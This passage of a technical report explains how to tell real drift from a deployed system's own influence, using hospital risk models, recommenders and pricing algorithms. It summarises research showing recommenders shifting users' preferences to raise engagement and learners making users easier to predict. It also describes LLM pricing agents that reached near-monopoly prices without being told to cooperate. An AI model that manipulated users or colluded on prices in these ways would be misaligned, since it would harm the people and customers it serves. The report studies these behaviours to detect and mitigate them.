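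2. **Accuracy in each subgroup.** The same figures must stay above set levels in every group that the hospital has named in advance. This takes more data, and testing many groups makes false alarms likelier unless the hospital corrects for it.
3. **No overconfident predictions.** No prediction may be more extreme than the true risk by more than a small tolerance δ, for any kind of patient.

In symbols, the third criterion is

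s · (f(x, a) − Pr(Y(a) = 1 | x)) ≤ δ

where s is +1 if the predicted risk is above 50% and −1 if it is below. With a tolerance of 2 points, a prediction of 30% fails if the true risk is 35%, and a prediction of 80% fails if the true risk is 75%.

The rule catches only predictions that are more extreme than the true risk, meaning farther from 50%. If a new clinic lowers the untreated risk of readmission from 30% to 22%, a model that still predicts 30% passes, because 30% is closer to 50%. Most readmission risks are well below 50%, so a hospital that also cares about exaggerated risks needs a second check.

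### The cumulative-sum chart

A hospital that tests its model every week will eventually get a false alarm by chance. The cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart, a standard tool from factory quality control, adds up small shortfalls and limits the risk of a false alarm over the whole monitoring period.

Suppose the hospital requires a positive predictive value of 40%, leaving treatment aside for now. Each flagged patient who stays well adds 0.4 to the total, and each one who has the predicted event subtracts 0.6. If the true rate is 40%, the additions and subtractions cancel on average. If it falls to 30%, the total rises by an average of 0.1 per flagged patient, or about 20 after 200 patients. Nobody knows when a decline began, so the chart uses the largest total over all possible starting dates and raises an alarm when that total crosses a control limit.

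Weighting makes the chart much noisier. If an untreated patient with a weight of 10 has the event, the chart drops by 9.6, which cancels the additions from 24 other patients. The chart for overconfident predictions needs no weights. It adds up how far each prediction was too extreme, given the treatment the patient got, so it can work without overlap. Unless treatment is random, the hospital must still have recorded the doctors' reasons for treatment.

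Every version also has to wait for outcomes. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* suggests tracking an earlier outcome as a warning, such as five-day survival for a model that predicts 30-day survival. This shortens the delay, but treatment also changes early outcomes.

### Which chart detects a decline fastest

Feng and colleagues tested the charts on simulated patients who arrived one at a time. After patient 500, the risk suddenly rose by 10% or 20%. The rise affected either treated or untreated outcomes, in all patients, a subgroup that the charts tracked, or a subgroup that they didn't, for a total of twelve settings. The researchers set each control limit to allow a 10% chance of a false alarm over 4,000 patients.

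A naive chart, which used the recorded outcomes without allowing for treatment, gave erratic results. It was the fastest when the whole population changed, but only because the positive predictive value had already dropped when doctors began to use the model. In other settings it was among the slowest. The chart for overconfident predictions was consistently the best of those that allowed for treatment, and its advantage was larger when the decline was small or affected fewer patients. The first two criteria each came second in some settings.

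Randomising treatment helped only in some cases. It sped up detection when the risk changed for patients who got an appointment, because doctors gave few appointments without randomisation. It slowed detection when the risk changed for patients without an appointment, because it left fewer patients in that group. It made little difference for the chart of overconfident predictions. Feng and colleagues therefore consider that chart, run on ordinary hospital data, a reasonable choice for this model.

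That recommendation seems sound for a hospital worried about rising risks. The simulation didn't include falling risks, and the criterion misses those for most patients. An alarm may also reflect either a new change or overconfidence that the model had for some small group from the start. The hospital should recalibrate the model before launch so that its predicted risks match observed rates. Otherwise, it may spend its time investigating faults that were there from the start.

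### When untreated patients are enough

Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2024) show in a companion paper, *Monitoring machine learning-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of performativity*, that the simple remedy can work if the hospital tracks the rate within each group of patients instead of the overall rate. Among the untreated patients in the septic shock example, the overall rate of 30% was misleading, but the rates within the two groups were still 60% (3 of 5) and 20% (3 of 15). If doctors treat more of the first group next year, the overall rate will fall further while the two group rates stay the same.

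The paper therefore monitors conditional measures, such as how often the event happens among untreated patients with a given score. It proves that a hospital can ignore the treated patients under either of two conditions:

- Among patients with the same score, the doctors' choice has nothing to do with what would happen without treatment. The hospital can make this more plausible by also comparing patients with the same age, blood pressure or other recorded features.
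- Doctors do use unrecorded information, but the bias this causes at each score stays constant over time.

The second condition allows untreated patients to have a different risk from other patients with the same score. Suppose patients with a score of 30% do have a 30% risk, but those whom doctors leave untreated have a 24% risk, because doctors notice who looks ill. If the untreated rate later rises to 29%, the hospital can infer that the risk for all patients with that score has risen by 5 points, provided doctors still choose whom to treat in the same way. But doctors may change how they choose. When the researchers simulated doctors who began to rely more on their own judgement just as the model declined, the chance of detecting the decline dropped by 30%.

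Trust in the model causes a harder problem. In another simulation, the risk changed most for patients with the highest scores. The more doctors followed the model, the fewer of these patients went untreated, and the longer detection took. At the highest level of trust, a chart with inverse-probability weights never detected the decline, even though the researchers gave it the true probabilities of treatment. When the decline also affected patients with low scores, trust made little difference to detection, because those patients still got standard care.

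### A nausea model during COVID-19

Feng and colleagues also ran their chart on past records from the University of California, San Francisco. They trained a model to predict nausea and vomiting after surgery, using operations from January 2018 to May 2019. The chart used 200 later patients as its reference and started monitoring in mid-December 2019, with a 20% chance of a false alarm. It raised an alarm in late 2020.

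The researchers give three possible reasons. The anaesthesia department had changed how it gave anti-nausea drugs, the pandemic had changed which patients had surgery, and the virus had affected many patients' health. The chart can't distinguish between them. It also couldn't have detected the model's own influence, because the study was retrospective and the scores didn't guide anyone's care. So the study shows that the chart can run on real records, but not that it works when doctors respond to a model.

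A second version of the model was retrained after every ten patients. Its monitoring began in October 2020 and detected no decline. Its AUC rose from 0.54 to 0.59, but both figures are close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. The two versions are also hard to compare because monitoring of the second started later.

### Correcting the figures

A chart reports that performance has changed but not by how much, which is one of the objections Ansari and colleagues raise to both papers. Their alternative is to estimate how many events the model prevented and add them back. For the positive predictive value, the formula is

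PPV = P(D | A) − CE(M) / P(A)

Here A means that the model raised an alert, whereas in the readmission diagram it meant the treatment. D means that the event happened. P(D | A) is the recorded share of alerts followed by the event, and P(A) is the share of patients with an alert. CE(M) is the change the model causes in the overall event rate. The hospital estimates this change from the effect of the treatment and the number of patients treated before and after launch.

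Suppose the 100 flagged patients came from 1,000, and nobody got early antibiotics before launch. The antibiotics lowered the risk by 20 percentage points for 8% of all patients, so CE(M) is −1.6 points. Dividing by the 10% who were flagged gives −16 points, and the corrected figure is 24% + 16% = 40%.

In a simulation with a million patients and 100 doctors, the recorded positive predictive value differed from its true value by about 65% when the model raised the treatment rate by 16 percentage points. The corrected figures closely followed the true values. The share of unflagged patients who stay well needs no correction, as long as the model affects doctors only through its alerts.

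The correction depends on knowing how well the treatment works. If the antibiotics lowered the risk by only 15 points, 28 flagged patients would go into shock, and the hospital's correction would give 44% instead of 40%. The hospital could then miss a 4-point decline in the model's performance. Ansari and colleagues expect the treatment's effect to stay constant in many cases, so one estimate would be enough, but they accept that hospitals may need to recheck it. Hospitals would certainly need to recheck it for antibiotics, because bacteria become resistant.

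According to the formula, the error should almost vanish when the treatment is scarce. For example, if an intensive care unit is always full, a model can change who gets a bed but not how many people do. But the error almost vanishes only if the hospital misjudges the benefit equally for the old and new groups of patients, which is doubtful when the model has changed who gets a bed.

Adding treatment to the model as another input is a poor substitute. Sicker patients get more treatment, so the model may learn that treatment raises the risk. It would then predict a higher risk for the patients whom doctors had made safer.

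### Evidence from hospitals

Researchers have mostly tested the methods above with simulated doctors, and reports from working systems seldom separate the causes of a decline. *Prospective validation and real-time implementation* describes a model that predicts death after surgery. Its AUC was modestly lower in live use than in the original study, and doctors acted on some of its predictions. But the original data included outpatients, who seldom die, while the live test covered inpatients. That difference probably made patients harder to rank by risk, so the lower AUC is weak evidence that the model had decayed or that treatment had prevented deaths it predicted.

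Records of how doctors respond to alerts can put an upper limit on how much treatment could have lowered a model's measured performance. According to *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of the Epic Sepsis Model's alerts in 2023. If doctors treated only those patients and halved their risk, a positive predictive value of 40% would fall to 37.4%, so a fall to 24% would need another explanation.

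Doctors' actions can also make the same model's predictions look too good. It reportedly identified high-risk patients in 87% of cases, but in only 63% when testers used data from before doctors suspected sepsis, and 53% when they used data from before anyone ordered a blood culture. The model had partly learned to detect signs that doctors were already worried. If doctors began ordering tests earlier, its apparent accuracy could change even though the patients and the model stayed the same. A monitor should therefore score predictions made before the first sign that doctors suspect sepsis separately from later ones.

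When a hospital runs several models, one can change the outcomes that another predicts. University of Michigan IHPI's *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?* points out that a sepsis model prevents deaths, which distorts the data for a model that predicts death. Someone who monitors only the mortality model would mistake this for drift in the environment. To trace the change to the sepsis model, the hospital has to keep a shared log of every model's alerts and the treatments that followed.

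Few hospitals can expect their supplier to have planned for this. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* cites a review that found only 9% of AI health tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for monitoring after launch. American and European regulators encourage monitoring but, as *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* notes, they don't specify how to detect a decline in performance.

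## Recommenders: separating changed tastes from changed recommendations

A recommender's operators know within seconds whether a reader clicked, while a hospital may wait a month to learn whether a patient came back. The operators also have far more data than the hospital, but each click depends on both what the reader wants and what the recommender showed them.

### How clicks mix taste with ranking

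Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, simulated this mixture. In their model, a user knows roughly how much they would like each item and picks the one with the highest value of

n^(−0.8) × P

where n is the item's place in the list and P is the part of its value that the user can judge in advance. Second place multiplies an item's appeal by 0.57, and tenth place by 0.16.

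Suppose a reader of the news app values an article on local politics at 0.6 and a sensational one at 0.4. If the sensational article is first, it scores 0.4 and the political one, in second place, scores 0.6 × 0.57 = 0.34, so the reader opens the sensational one. In the opposite order, the reader opens the political one, so the same taste produces two different logs. If the operators retrain on the first log, the new model will probably put sensational articles first again, and the reader will seem to like them in the next log too.

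Chaney and colleagues ran the simulation with 100 users and several recommenders, including one that ranked items at random and an ideal one that knew everyone's true tastes. To measure how similar users' behaviour became, they paired each user with the most similar other user and divided the number of items both had chosen by the number either had chosen. When they trained the recommenders once, this overlap rose slightly, then returned to the level under ideal recommendations. When they retrained in every period, every recommender except the random one raised the overlap above that level, and the overlap kept rising without any matching gain for users. Users who got the least value from the system tended to be those whose behaviour had converged the most.

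The simulated users' tastes never changed, so a monitor who concluded from these logs that people's interests were converging would have been wrong. But because the simulation assumes fixed tastes, it provides no evidence about whether real recommenders also change them. *T-RECS* (2021), a tool for simulating recommenders, includes a version of the experiment, which makes it easier to try other assumptions.

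Old clicks also make a biased test set. They favour models that resemble the one that produced them, so an offline comparison can make a better recommender look worse. Chaney and colleagues advise operators to log recommendations as well as users' behaviour. Analysts can then give more weight to clicks on items the recommender seldom showed. In a preliminary trial, weighting of this general kind made users better off and their behaviour less uniform.

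### Exposure, habits and preferences

When readers click on more sensational articles than they did a year ago, the recommender could have contributed in three ways. It may simply offer more of them. Readers may have learned how to use the app differently, for example by trusting the top slot or ignoring a box that used to disappoint them. Or they may have come to want different things. These changes look alike in a click log, but they should respond differently to two tests:

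| What changed | If both groups now see the same items | Choices made outside the app |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | The difference disappears at once | No difference |
| Habits | The difference persists, then fades as readers relearn | Little or no difference |
| Preferences | The difference persists and may last | A difference here too |

The boundary between habits and preferences is blurred, and a habit of reading sensational news could easily carry over to other sites. Exposure is much more clearly distinct from both, and Google has measured the difference.

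### Google's user-learning experiments

Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, studied whether showing people more search ads, or worse ones, teaches them to ignore ads. They call this ads blindness, and they call the opposite, a growing willingness to click, ads sightedness.

Running an ordinary A/B test for months didn't answer the question. The immediate effect of a change in the ads was usually much larger than the learned effect, and it also varied with the season and with other updates to Google's systems. Even small variations could hide the learning, and the researchers found it practically impossible to remove them with a statistical model. They changed the design of the experiment instead:

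1. In a pre-period, both groups get the old system, A. This checks that the groups are alike.
2. In the treatment period, which usually lasts about three months, one group gets the new system, B, and the other keeps A.
3. In a post-period, both groups get A again.

Since both groups see the same system in the post-period, any difference in their clicking must come from what they experienced earlier. But experimenters can't measure this difference until the treatment is over.

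A second design gives results while the experiment is still running. Google identified people by cookies, small files that a website stores in a browser. The researchers kept the group that had B throughout, but each day they also drew a new random group of cookies from a large pool that normally got A, and gave them B for that day only. On any given day, both groups saw B, but the first had seen it for weeks and the second was used to A. The difference in their behavior measures what the first group had learned so far.

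At the news app, the figures on day 90 might look like this:

| Readers | Share who open a sensational article that day |
|---|---|
| On the old model throughout | 20% |
| Switched to the new model today | 24% |
| On the new model for 90 days | 26% |

An ordinary A/B test would show a difference of 6 points, of which 4 come from the different recommendations (24 − 20) and 2 from the previous three months of exposure (26 − 24). If the operators then put everyone back on the old model and the long-exposed readers open sensational articles on 21.5% of days, the post-period gives a learned effect of 1.5 points (21.5 − 20) instead of 2. The two designs measure the effect of the same experience under different models, so they can disagree for the same reason that the order matters in the three-part split.

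Hohnhold and colleagues followed ten changes to the number and ranking of ads. In each case, people's willingness to click approached a new steady level roughly exponentially, and one learning rate fitted all ten reasonably well. If half of the remaining learning happens every 30 days, for example, a 90-day study captures 87.5% of the total and a four-week test only 48%. Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015), in *Focus on the Long-Term*, report that the quality of the ads people had previously seen or clicked drove the learning. The effects on phones were strong enough that Google cut the number of ads in its mobile search results by about half over two years.

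The researchers think it unlikely that the results only reflect peculiarities of browsers that keep their cookies for months, because ad quality predicted the size of the effect and larger treatments had larger effects. These patterns are good evidence that users' experience with search ads changes how often they click on them. But the measurements were averages over whole groups, and the effects of changing the page's design were much harder to predict than the effects of changing the ads.

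The method takes more care with a personalised feed, because two groups of readers given the same model still get different recommendations based on their histories. Some of the 2 points at the news app may arise because the new model offers more sensational articles to people who have clicked on them for 90 days. To isolate changes in the readers themselves, the operators could show both groups the same unpersonalised list for a week. The newly switched readers may also click out of curiosity on their first day, which would make the learned effect look smaller than it is.

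### When two recommenders train on the same data

An A/B test of recommenders has another flaw if both models keep training on everyone's clicks, because each then also learns from clicks on the other's recommendations. Brennan, Lin and colleagues call the resulting error symbiosis bias (*Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*, 2023).

Suppose the news app's new model tries out more new articles, so its data are more informative. If a model trained only on data from the new model's readers, it would get people to read 4 extra articles a week. With data from the old model's readers, the gain would be 2. The gain is proportional to the amount of data, and the models are otherwise equally good. Launching the new model for everyone would therefore beat keeping the old one by 2 articles. With half the readers on each model, the possible tests give:

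| Design | Gain, new model | Gain, old model | Measured advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled training data | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Each model trains only on its own readers | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Whole communities get one model, and 80% of what a model learns about readers comes from their own community | 3.8 | 2.2 | 1.6 |
| Full launch of one model or the other | 4 | 2 | 2 |

With pooled data, the old model also benefits from the new one's exploration, so the new model's advantage vanishes. Splitting the data prevents this but leaves each model with only half as much to learn from. This introduces another error, which can grow if the groups differ in size. One remedy is to compare two groups of equal size and leave everyone else on the old model, outside the analysis.

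Brennan and colleagues also simulated a design that splits both readers and items, so that each group sees only its own half of the catalogue. All three designs were less biased than pooling. Splitting both readers and items generally worked best at the setting they highlight. Assigning clusters of similar users worked least well, although it didn't add the errors that come from having less data. In the worst cases, the pooled test overstated by nearly a factor of ten how often people took up recommendations.

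Their evidence from a live system comes from a large recommender that promoted recently published items in a quarter of countries. People in the other countries also consumed more recent items, and the increase was larger where their tastes overlapped more with those of the treated countries. One would expect this pattern if data had leaked between models, but the comparison is correlational, and countries with similar tastes may also follow the same trends.

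The leak makes drift harder to explain because it affects the holdout. If the old model keeps training on everyone's clicks, the holdout's readers drift towards whatever the new model promotes, and the operators will attribute that movement to the world. Freezing the old model prevents this, but the model then goes stale. Retraining it only on the holdout's clicks avoids both problems if the holdout is large enough to train a decent model, which a 1% holdout may not be.

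### Preference shifts and the "natural" baseline

The experiments so far measure behaviour. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) instead tried to estimate users' preferences, and to do so before a recommender is launched.

The method trains a neural network on records of what people were offered and what they chose. The network estimates each person's current preferences, and an assumed rule turns preferences into choices. The analyst can then simulate a new recommender step by step. The recommender makes an offer, the network predicts the choice, and that choice is added to the history the network uses to estimate the person's next preferences. Without the choice rule, the same clicks could reflect a change in taste or a change in how people choose.

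To decide which shifts are worrying, the researchers compare them with "natural" ones, which they define as the shifts that would occur with a recommender that offers items at random. The distance between the two is

D = Σ E[value of the chosen items to the user as they are now − value of the same items to the user as they would have been]

with the sum taken over time. A large D means that people like what they choose only because the recommender has changed them.

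They tested this on simulated users who gradually adopt preferences that are easier to satisfy. One recommender maximised immediate engagement, and another used reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) to maximise engagement over time. A third was like the second but with a penalty for shifting preferences. The scores show how much users valued the items they chose, judged by three sets of preferences:

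| Recommender | Current preferences | Starting preferences | "Natural" preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender did best on engagement, the only one of these scores that a company normally sees, and worst on the other two. These scores use the simulation's true preferences, which give D = 7.49 + 1.09 = 8.58 for the long-term recommender. The network's own estimates give only 5.58 − 2.05 = 3.53. The network's estimates still showed the penalised recommender to be safer, so the method may be useful for choosing between designs. It is much less suitable for estimating how much of a past drift the recommender caused, since it missed more than half of the shift even in a simulation that its designers had built.

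Carroll and colleagues ask what would count as a natural shift in preferences. Their ideal is the path a person's preferences would take if they could survey all the available content and choose freely among it. Nobody can observe that path, so random recommendations serve as a stand-in. But a random feed also influences people, since it may bore them or introduce them to subjects they would never have looked for. It also depends on the catalogue. If publishers have filled the catalogue with sensational articles because an earlier recommender promoted them, a random feed will be sensational too. The researchers also acknowledge a deeper objection, that people may not have fixed preferences for a method to recover.

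These objections seem decisive against treating the random feed as neutral, but a monitor can measure drift without a neutral baseline. For example, it might find that readers want more sensational news than they would have wanted after a year with a plain list of the latest articles. That finding is meaningful whether or not the list is neutral. The report only has to name the list as the baseline, because a different baseline would give a different number.

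### Recommenders that profit from changing their users

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies when a learning system starts to gain accuracy by making its users easier to predict. The system could do this by changing users' interests or by driving away those whose clicks are hard to predict.

In a very simple test, a system predicts two random numbers at each step. Both average zero, so the best prediction for each is zero. But if the system predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other stops varying at the next step and becomes easy to predict. Predicting just over 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error and removes the other number's variance from the next step's error. If that variance is 1, this benefits a system that takes later steps into account, but not one that minimises only its present error.

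Systems trained in the ordinary way passed the test. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs several copies of a system in parallel and periodically replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best. With this addition, systems often made the deliberate mistake, although the measure of error was the same. The replacement step selects copies based on their results after many steps, so it favours those that happened to have made their own future easier.

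Krueger and colleagues built a simulated news recommender in which recommendations change users' interests. Population-based training made those interests drift earlier, faster and further, and it changed the user base more for the same accuracy. Because the simulation assumes that recommendations change users, it shows that the training method can amplify this effect but not how large the effect is in practice. One remedy is to move copies of the model between separate groups of users so that none benefits from its earlier influence. This worked in the simple tests but not in the news simulation.

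A company that tests many versions for months and keeps whichever retains the most readers may be doing something similar by hand. So a monitor who finds drift in users' interests should check how the company trains and selects its models, and over what period it scores them, even if the stated objective never changed. But an incentive is only a reason to suspect the system. Carroll and colleagues' recommender for immediate engagement had no incentive to plan ahead, and it still shifted its simulated users, though less than their long-term recommender did.

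### Attributing drift in attitudes

Drift in attitudes is harder to attribute than drift in clicks, because a platform's logs don't contain attitudes. For example, the Twitter holdout that Huszár and colleagues analysed showed that the personalised timeline changed which politicians' posts people saw, but it didn't measure whether anyone's opinions changed.

A long experiment can also show no effect on one outcome when another might have changed. Collis, in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, studied Facebook users who had seen no ads in a nine-year experiment. They did not value Facebook significantly differently from users who saw ads. At Google, by contrast, a few months of different ads changed how people clicked. The companies and the ads differed, but the results are compatible anyway, because people can learn to ignore ads without valuing the service less. Neither result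 is much evidence about political attitudes.

How much a null result on attitudes rules out depends on its precision and on how effects build up over time. Suppose an experiment gives 5,000 people a new feed for three months, keeps 5,000 on the old one, and finds no difference in a surveyed attitude, with a 95% interval of about ±0.04 standard deviations. Suppose also that the average attitude among the platform's users has moved by 0.2 standard deviations in the two years since the new feed launched. If the feed's effect levels off within three months, as may happen with much of the learning about ads, the feed explains at most about a fifth of the movement. If the effect keeps growing at the same rate, its upper limit after two years, or eight three-month periods, is 8 × 0.04 = 0.32 standard deviations, so the feed could explain the whole movement.

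Repeating the survey during the experiment would help tell these cases apart, but only if the effect is large enough to measure.

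## Pricing systems: separating demand shifts from the effect of one's own prices

A pricing system learns about customers from its sales, and every sale depends partly on a price the system chose. Suppose an online shop sells a lamp for $10, and weekly sales fall from 20 to 16. Fewer people may want lamps this year, which would be environmental drift. The shop's own pricing may also have caused the fall. Customers may have noticed its frequent discounts and be waiting for the next one, they may have tired of the changing prices and left, or a rival may have answered the shop's last discount with a bigger one.

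### The stuck seller

Before the fall, suppose the shop believed that it would sell 40 − 2p lamps a week at a price of p dollars. Its expected revenue was then p(40 − 2p), which is highest at $10. But true demand was 30 − p:

| Price | Sales the shop expected | True sales | True revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| $8 | 24 | 22 | $176 |
| $10 | 20 | 20 | $200 |
| $12 | 16 | 18 | $216 |
| $15 | 10 | 15 | $225 |

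At $10 the shop sold exactly what it expected, so it never learned that a price of $15 would bring in another $25 a week. Its logs lack overlap, like those of the chain of shops with the displays.

The mistake also distorts the shop's response to real drift. Suppose fewer people now want lamps and true demand is 26 − p, so sales at $10 fall to 16. The best price is now $13. But if the shop still thinks that each extra dollar loses two sales, it will conclude that demand is 36 − 2p and cut the price to $9. It then sells 17 lamps instead of the 18 it expected, which looks as if demand has weakened further, so it cuts the price again. The price settles at about $8.67. The shop lowered its estimate of demand after every cut, although true demand fell only once, before the first cut.

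### How sellers get stuck

In *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies*, Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi (2010) studied a seller who knows that one of two demand curves is true, but not which, and offers a price to one customer at a time. In their main example, a customer offered price p buys with probability 1.4 − 0.9p on the first curve and 0.8 − 0.3p on the second. The best price is 0.78 on the first curve and 1.33 on the second. The curves cross at a price of 1, where the probability of buying is 0.5 on both.

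After each customer, the seller updates the probability that the second curve is true and charges the price with the highest expected profit on the next sale. If that probability is two-thirds, the price is 1. At that price a sale is equally likely on both curves, so the seller learns nothing and charges 1 again. Harrison and colleagues prove that, with straight-line demand, the probability can approach two-thirds but never jump past it. A seller who starts at 50% therefore always gets stuck if the second curve is true and, by their formula, has a 50% chance of getting stuck if the first is true. A stuck seller loses 6% or 8% of the best possible profit on every later customer, depending on the curve.

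Sellers who ignore learning usually get stuck in the paper's examples, but not always. In one example with S-shaped demand curves, the price that looks best jumps over the crossing point, and the seller soon learns the true demand curve.

The remedy in this simple setting is to charge a test price whenever the probability comes close to two-thirds. In simulations with 2,000 customers, the best version lost only the ideal profit from about four customers. With a test price of 1, the loss rose to the profit from 144 customers, because the seller learns nothing from a trial at the crossing point.

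### Deliberate price variation

Real sellers seldom know where the possible curves cross. den Boer and Zwart (2014), in *Simultaneously Learning and Optimizing Using Controlled Variance Pricing*, therefore require a minimum amount of variation in the prices charged so far:

Var(p₁, …, p_t) ≥ c · t^(α−1)

Here t is the number of selling periods, c sets the overall amount of variation, and α, between ½ and 1, controls how slowly the minimum shrinks. The seller charges the price that looks best unless it would break this rule. In that case, the seller charges the price that looks best outside a "taboo interval" around the average past price.

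The seller provably finds the best price eventually. With α just above ½, the total revenue lost grows slightly faster than the square root of time, which is close to the best any method can achieve in several settings. If the loss grew exactly with the square root, a seller who ran the method four times as long would lose twice as much in total, so the average loss per period would halve.

The lamp shop can estimate what a trial would cost. Suppose that, before demand fell, it had tossed a coin each week to decide whether to charge d dollars more or d dollars less than $10. This lowers its average revenue by d² dollars a week. If weekly sales have a standard deviation of 4.5 lamps, the shop needs about 159/d² weeks for an 80% chance of showing that an extra dollar doesn't lose two sales. That is three years with d = 1 and 18 weeks with d = 3. The trial costs about $160 either way, and the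 shop would recover that within seven weeks of moving to $15 if demand is still a straight line beyond the highest price tested.

Both papers assume that demand never changes, which is why den Boer and Zwart can let price variation shrink towards zero. A seller who expects drift should keep varying prices permanently, at randomly chosen times.

### Customers who learn the pattern

*Dynamic Pricing with Demand Learning and Reference Effects* (den Boer and Keskin, 2022) models customers who compare each price with a reference price that changes over time and that the seller can't observe. If customers dislike losses more than they like gains, a price $1 above the reference loses more sales than a price $1 below it adds. A long discount could lower the reference price and so reduce later sales at the normal price, even if people want the product as much as ever.

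Customers can also exploit a seller who learns. *Is Learning Effective in Dynamic Strategic Interactions* (2025) describes a seller who repeatedly offers an item to one buyer and sets each price based on the buyer's earlier answers. A buyer who knows this may refuse a fair price to get a lower one later. The paper proves that no such pricing policy earns more on average than the best fixed price.

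Waiting and stocking up also bias price trials. Suppose the shop, with true demand still at 30 − p, cuts its price to $8 for one week, and four people buy a lamp they would otherwise have bought the next week. The shop sells 26 lamps instead of 22 that week, then 16 instead of 20 when the price returns to $10. Comparing the two weeks suggests that each extra dollar loses five sales, but the true figure is one. If the shop fitted a straight line through those two points, it would estimate a best price of $6.60, so its own discount would lead it to cut the price further. This is the carryover problem of switchback experiments, and longer trial periods reduce it in the same way.

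### Rivals whose price trials move together

Deliberate variation can still mislead a seller if its rivals vary their prices at the same time. Hansen, Misra and Pai (2021), in *Algorithmic Collusion*, simulated two sellers, each of which tried out prices as if it had no competitor. Each one's demand was

0.48 − 0.9p + 0.6r

where p is its own price and r is its rival's. If the rival's price moves independently, raising p by 0.1 loses 0.09 units of sales. If the rival always raises its price by the same amount, the loss is only 0.09 − 0.06 = 0.03. The seller ignores r, so it concludes that its customers hardly care about price. In an online appendix, Hansen and colleagues (2020) show where this leads. Sellers whose past prices were unrelated settle at the competitive price of 0.4, while sellers whose prices always moved together choose 0.8, the price that a monopoly owning both would charge.

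Two sellers can end up trying the same prices at the same time without coordinating. Each seller's algorithm scores every price by its average profit so far, plus a bonus if the price has seldom been tried, and picks the price with the highest score. When demand has little random variation, two copies of the algorithm get nearly the same results from the same prices and so make the same next choice. With the noisiest demand, the median price after two million periods was 0.47, and the two sellers' prices were within a cent of each other in 3% of runs. With the least noisy demand, the median price was 0.75, and the prices were that close in 69% of runs.

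When both sellers instead used an algorithm that chose a price at random 1% of the time, the median stayed at about 0.41. The key condition is that the two sellers' trials are independent of each other. The rule from den Boer and Zwart contains no random draw, so two sellers with the same software might vary their prices in step.

To someone monitoring one of these sellers, customers would seem to have become less sensitive to price. Hansen and colleagues looked for signs of this in data on 830 Amazon products from 2014 and 2015. The top two sellers charged more, relative to other sellers, for products with the steadiest demand (judged by how regularly new reviews appeared). That fits the theory, but the researchers couldn't observe the sellers' algorithms or costs and don't claim that this mechanism explains the pattern.

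### German petrol stations

The best field evidence comes from Germany, where fuel stations must report every price change and pricing software became widely available in 2017. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) examines what happened to margins, the gap between retail and wholesale prices.

Nobody published a list of the stations that had adopted the software, so the researchers inferred which ones had. According to a summary by two of the team (Clark and Ershov, 2023), they looked for sudden shifts in how often a station changed its price, how fast it responded to rivals, and how strongly it reacted to oil prices and to local weather. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these four measures shifted suddenly within four weeks. About 20% of stations met this test, mostly in the summer of 2017.

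Adopters might have had better managers or faced different local conditions. To allow for this, the researchers predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted, because a brand's headquarters may help pay for software. Using this method, they estimated that adoption raised margins by roughly 15%.

Margins rose only at stations that had competitors, whereas software that merely forecast demand better should also help stations without any. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted the software, and were then almost 40% higher than in markets where none had. Stations in these markets also became quicker to match a rival's price cut, but no more likely to follow a price rise.

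This is good evidence that the software weakened competition, but it depends on having identified the adopters correctly. Faster responses to rivals were one of the signs of adoption, so a station that began matching its rivals for some other reason could count as an adopter. An earlier draft by Assad and colleagues (2021) used three signs instead of four, and found that 30% of stations had adopted the software and margins rose by 9%. So the direction of the effect is more certain than its size. The researchers also couldn't tell whether competing stations used the same software. Harrington (2024) notes that software from a2i Systems was widely adopted in Germany.

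In the 2021 draft, margins began to rise only about a year after all the stations in a market had adopted algorithmic pricing. A station that compared its margins just before and just after adoption would have found no increase, and might later have attributed the rise to market conditions.

### Simulated pricing agents

In a simulation, demand stays fixed and the researchers know the competitive price, so they can rule out a change in customers as the cause of higher prices. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues found in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing and Collusion* that sellers using Q-learning, a trial-and-error learning method, consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price without communicating. But such algorithms need long and costly training.

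Language models don't need that training. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had two GPT-4 agents set prices for 300 periods. Each agent saw both sellers' past prices but only its own sales and profit, and wrote plans for its next turn. The agents were told to maximise long-run profit, with no mention of cooperating, yet prices rose above the competitive level. Prices were much higher when the instructions repeated the aim of profit than when they pointed out that undercutting a competitor usually sells more. With the repeated aim, profits were close to a monopoly's.

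Fish and colleagues also went back to earlier points in the runs and replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent then set a higher price, so the written plans affected its behaviour. In the August 2026 version of the paper, they report that the main results also hold for GPT-5.2.

The strength of the effect varies between models. Garra (2026) repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1 in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*. Prices ended above the competitive level in 76% of runs with the first version of the instructions and in 29% with the second, where the average price was below that level. Adding a warning to the instructions lowered prices only partly. Charging the agents expected damages for high prices brought prices close to the competitive level.

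Agents can also affect sales of individual products. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) found that agents choosing how much of several products to sell divided the products between them. A firm using such an agent might see sales of one product collapse even though customers wanted it as much as before.

Unlike the German software, these agents can change their prices overnight if a few words in their instructions change. A pricing team should therefore log every change to the instructions and run the old and new versions on the same market history before looking for a cause in customer behavior.

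### Tests for a pricing team

If the system itself hasn't changed, the team can compare what each explanation of falling sales predicts:

| Test | Weaker demand | Customers wait or leave | Rivals react |
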